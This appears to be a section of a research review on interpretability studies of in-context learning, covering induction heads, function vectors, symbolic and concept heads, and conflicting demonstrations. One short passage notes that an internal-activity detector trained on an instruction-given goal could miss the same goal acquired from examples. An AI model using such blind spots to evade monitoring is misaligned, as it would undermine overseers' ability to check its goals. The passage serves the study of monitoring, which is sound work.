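Induction heads and function vectors are two proposed explanations of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them using ablation. They replaced each chosen head's output with its average over many prompts, which removes the information specific to the current prompt. They tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

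The two kinds of head were mostly separate. In seven models, the top 2% of each kind had no heads in common, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15%. But the heads that produced function vectors also tended to score fairly high as induction heads, and vice versa. Removing the best induction heads could therefore also remove some that helped produce function vectors. To avoid this, Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test without removing the top heads of the other kind.

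In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy on tasks with ten examples about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads still reduced it substantially. The difference grew with model size, and in the smallest model, removing either kind had a similar effect.

Earlier researchers had credited induction heads with in-context learning partly because they used a different measure of it: how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more in most of the models, probably because ordinary text contains many repeated phrases. A test of how well a model continues a long document may therefore reveal little about how it learns a task from examples.

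Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads through training in seven models. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started as induction heads, but none changed in the other direction. The researchers suggest that copying may be a step toward the more abstract mechanism. They also consider whether some heads do both, but this fits less well with the harm to performance from removing function-vector heads that score low on copying.

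Şahin and colleagues tested whether models need this stepping stone. They trained one model with 1 billion parameters normally and another without any reward for predicting tokens that an induction head could have copied, which excluded 31.7% of the training tokens. The second model was 66% less accurate than the ordinary one at repeating random sequences. Yet on 34 tasks whose answers required more than copying, it scored 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the researchers kept the answer out of the examples, it scored 22.1% and the ordinary model scored 15.1%.

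Heads that produce function vectors still developed in the second model. A strong copying mechanism therefore doesn't seem necessary for learning tasks from examples, even if induction heads often turn into function-vector heads in normal training. However, the second model had some weak induction heads, and both models performed poorly on the tasks.

### Copying roles and meanings

Some attention heads copy something more abstract than a token. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studies how the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 completes patterns of arbitrary tokens. In an ABA pattern, such as "cat pen cat", the third token repeats the first, and in an ABB pattern, such as "cat pen pen", it repeats the second. After two examples, the model completed a third correctly 95% of the time, even though the examples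 shared no tokens.

Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads that appear to work in sequence. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, mark each token by its role, such as "same as the first". Symbolic induction heads then predict the role that comes next in the pattern, much as ordinary induction heads predict the next token. Retrieval heads, in later layers, look up the token that has this role in the unfinished example.

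The evidence comes from patching, which means copying internal activity from one prompt into another. Suppose one prompt follows the ABA pattern and ends with "sun hat", while the other follows ABB and ends with "hat sun". The right completion is "sun" in both. If a head carries only the token "sun", copying its output from the second prompt into the first should change nothing. If it carries the role "same as the second", the model should now complete "sun hat" with "hat", which neither prompt would produce without patching. Patching the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads pushed the model towards "hat".

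This result comes closer to Hahn and Chater's idea of following a rule than most of the behavioural evidence does, because the model represents the role separately from the token and uses that representation. But each step still relies on attention, which involves comparison with earlier tokens. A model can thus implement a rule about tokens by using the similarity between their roles. The result covers only one model and two very simple patterns.

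In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a similar division between copying tokens and copying meanings. They identified token induction heads by their effect on the next token in a random sequence. To find concept induction heads, they used words made of several tokens, such as "waxwing", and measured each head's effect on the second token before the model had produced the first. A head that raises the second token's probability this early may be copying the whole word.

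Feucht and colleagues then removed each kind of head from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Without the best concept heads, the models did much worse at translation, synonyms and opposites but could still copy text exactly. Without the best token heads, the models generally lost the ability to copy nonsense but could still translate, although this pattern was less clear in one model. When they removed 32 token heads from Llama 3 and asked it to copy a short Python program, it wrote a different program that did the same thing.

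The two routes may help explain why models in Camassa and Shiller's experiment followed instructions less often when the earlier replies contradicting them were identical. If every earlier assistant turn begins with "EU", an induction head can match the marker that opens the next turn to the earlier markers and will raise the probability of "EU". Varied replies in French have no single token to copy, but the model could still imitate their language through heads that represent the task or the meaning. Nobody appears to have removed either kind of head in that experiment, so this explanation remains untested.

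### The same task from an instruction and from examples

When a prompt gives a goal in words and by example, the model could turn both into one representation of the task. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* by extracting function vectors from instructions as well as from demonstrations. They used about 50 simple tasks from earlier work, such as naming a country's capital, and 12 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

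A larger Llama model wrote many instructions for each task, and the researchers kept the five that worked best. Todd and colleagues' method also needs a prompt that doesn't show the task, which they made by shuffling the answers in the examples. Instructions have no answers to shuffle, so Davidson and colleagues replaced them with three kinds of text of about the same length: random-looking strings of tokens, excerpts from Wikipedia, and instructions for other tasks. The rest of the procedure was the same, and each vector came from the 20 most influential heads.

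Instructions produced working function vectors. In the best models, adding one when the prompt contained only the question raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%.

However, the vectors came mostly from different heads. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model answered 85% of questions correctly after either ten demonstrations or a good instruction, yet only 4 of the 20 most influential heads were the same in both cases. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, 7 were the same. The expected overlap by chance was less than one head in both models. So demonstrations and instructions use partly overlapping mechanisms, even when they lead to about equally accurate answers.

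Davidson and colleagues also measured how much each group of heads helped with each kind of prompt. The table shows how many percentage points the probability of the correct answer rose, on average, when they replaced one head's output in the 8-billion-parameter chat model.

| Heads identified with | In prompts with demonstrations | In prompts with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 1.47 | 0.19 |
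| Instructions | 0.37 | 0.67 |

Each group of attention heads worked best on the kind of prompt used to identify it. This effect was larger for the heads identified with demonstrations, which suggests that the model handles instructions through more heads that each contribute less. The heads identified with instructions were more useful on demonstration prompts than the heads identified with demonstrations were on instruction prompts.

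The researchers found a similar asymmetry when they built mixed vectors, using the heads identified with one kind of prompt but recording their activity on the other kind. All the mixed vectors worked less well than the normal ones, but combining instruction heads with activity from demonstrations usually worked better than the reverse. The researchers think that learning from demonstrations may be more basic to language models, and that following instructions draws partly on heads that play a minor role in that learning.

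The effects of training a model to follow instructions support this view. In OLMo 2, demonstrations produced good function vectors even before this training. Vectors from instructions improved when the model learned to imitate good responses, and improved again with preference training, which taught it to favour the better of two responses. They hardly changed during the final reinforcement learning. In Camassa and Shiller's tests of a later OLMo model, preference training also helped the model keep to its instruction, and reinforcement learning did not. The two results may have a common cause, but no one has tested this.

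Adding both vectors at once usually gave higher accuracy than adding either alone. Part of the benefit comes from the larger change that two vectors make to the model's activity. When Davidson and colleagues added the same vector twice as a control, this worked about as well for some models as adding one of each. The control was less successful when the researchers tested vectors on the other kind of prompt or added them at the best layer for each model, so some of the benefit probably also comes from instructions and demonstrations contributing different information.

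It is harder to say whether the model represents a different task in each case. Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors differed greatly even between two formats of demonstration, so format could partly explain the gap between instructions and demonstrations. Concept-vector heads might show more agreement, but Davidson and colleagues did not look for them. They also point out that failing to find a common representation does not prove that none exists.

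### A goal given both ways

These results suggest that if a model working as an office assistant were given an instruction and a dozen sorted messages, different attention heads would process the instruction and the examples, then add their contributions to the same internal vector, rather than simply merging the two into one goal. If the instruction and the examples call for the same action, the contributions would reinforce each other, which could explain why prompts with both often work better than prompts with only one.

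If all the urgent messages in the examples came from colleagues, the instruction would favour putting an urgent message from a customer first, while the examples might favour leaving it for later. The outcome would then depend on which influence was stronger. Making the instruction more emphatic might strengthen its influence without changing what the model had taken from the examples.

Davidson et al. did not test such a conflict, because their instructions and demonstrations always described the same task. The closest evidence is that vectors from instructions worked poorly when the prompt contained ten examples with shuffled answers. Vectors from demonstrations worked much better there, but the researchers had selected them for this kind of prompt. Shuffled answers also don't suggest a particular rival task, unlike the examples from colleagues.

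The separate mechanisms would also complicate monitoring. A developer might train a detector to recognise the internal activity produced by the instruction "put colleagues first". The detector could miss the same goal when the model has picked it up from examples.

### One wrong demonstration

Examples can also conflict with one another. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, tested four Llama and Qwen models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on two tasks that required inferring a rule from examples. In one, the models had to work out which arithmetic operation the examples used and apply it to new numbers. In the other, they learned invented words, such as "blimontar glemorax" for "red hat". Without examples, the models did no better than chance on either task.

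The researchers then changed a single example so that it followed a different rule. Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58 in the arithmetic task. It still fell when seven correct examples accompanied the wrong one. In the arithmetic task, when the change made Qwen3-4B switch from a right answer to a wrong one, the wrong answer followed the operation in the changed example 81% of the time, compared with 71% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2.

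The models had therefore taken an operation from the wrong example and applied it to new numbers, rather than just being confused or copying that example's answer. This looks like rule use, but a learner that weighed all the examples equally should have preferred the operation in the other seven. The position of the wrong example also affected how much harm it did, although every example was equally informative. A model may thus apply a rule, but the position of an example may influence which rule it applies.

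To see where this happened, Jiao and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect each operation from the model's internal activity. With one wrong example in the prompt, the classifiers could detect both operations from the early and middle layers onwards. The researchers also converted each layer's activity directly into a prediction, using prompts that asked the model to name the rule. Clear predictions appeared only in late layers. In the last layer shown, adding the wrong example lowered the probability of the correct rule from 53% to 39%, and the wrong rule then had a probability of 22%.

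They then identified two groups of heads. Vulnerability heads, mostly in early and middle layers, attended unusually strongly to certain positions, and their output changed sharply when the example there was wrong. Susceptible heads, in late layers, shifted their support from the correct rule to the wrong one. Removing a small number of these heads improved performance on prompts with a wrong example by more than 10%. Removing the vulnerability heads also reduced the susceptible heads' support for the wrong rule, which suggests that the wrong example affects the later heads through the earlier ones.

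In the office, one wrongly sorted message might have a similar effect if its position in the prompt gave it extra influence on the model. A developer could check by moving the message and seeing whether the assistant's decisions change.

### What removing a head can show

Ablation shows that a head contributes to an answer, but not how. Removing a function-vector head could hurt performance whether the head stores an abstract task or averages the examples' answers by similarity. In Todd and colleagues' experiments, the most influential heads attended mostly to the answers in the examples, but their output was still general enough to make the model perform the task without any examples.

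Lists of important heads also depend on the method used to find them. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selected ten heads in GPT-J by how far their activity on a task departed from a general prediction. On one language task, Todd and colleagues' method had selected only two of the same ten heads. Function vectors built from the average outputs of the new heads scored 0.40, compared with 0.27 for Todd and colleagues' heads. A small overlap between two lists, such as the 4 heads in 20 that instructions and demonstrations shared, is therefore weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than it seems.

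Most of the tasks could be answered with a word or a number, and most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Nobody has traced these heads in an agent that keeps buying the wrong stocks after many quarters of trading. Outside researchers also can't change the internal activity of the leading commercial models, which they would need to do to trace the heads there.

The office version of the partial exposure test could connect this work more directly to the choice between rules and similarity. Researchers could check whether adding the colleague's routine message to the prompt makes the heads compare messages by urgency alone. If restoring the sender information changed the assistant's decision, they would know that the model had not been using it and which heads were responsible.
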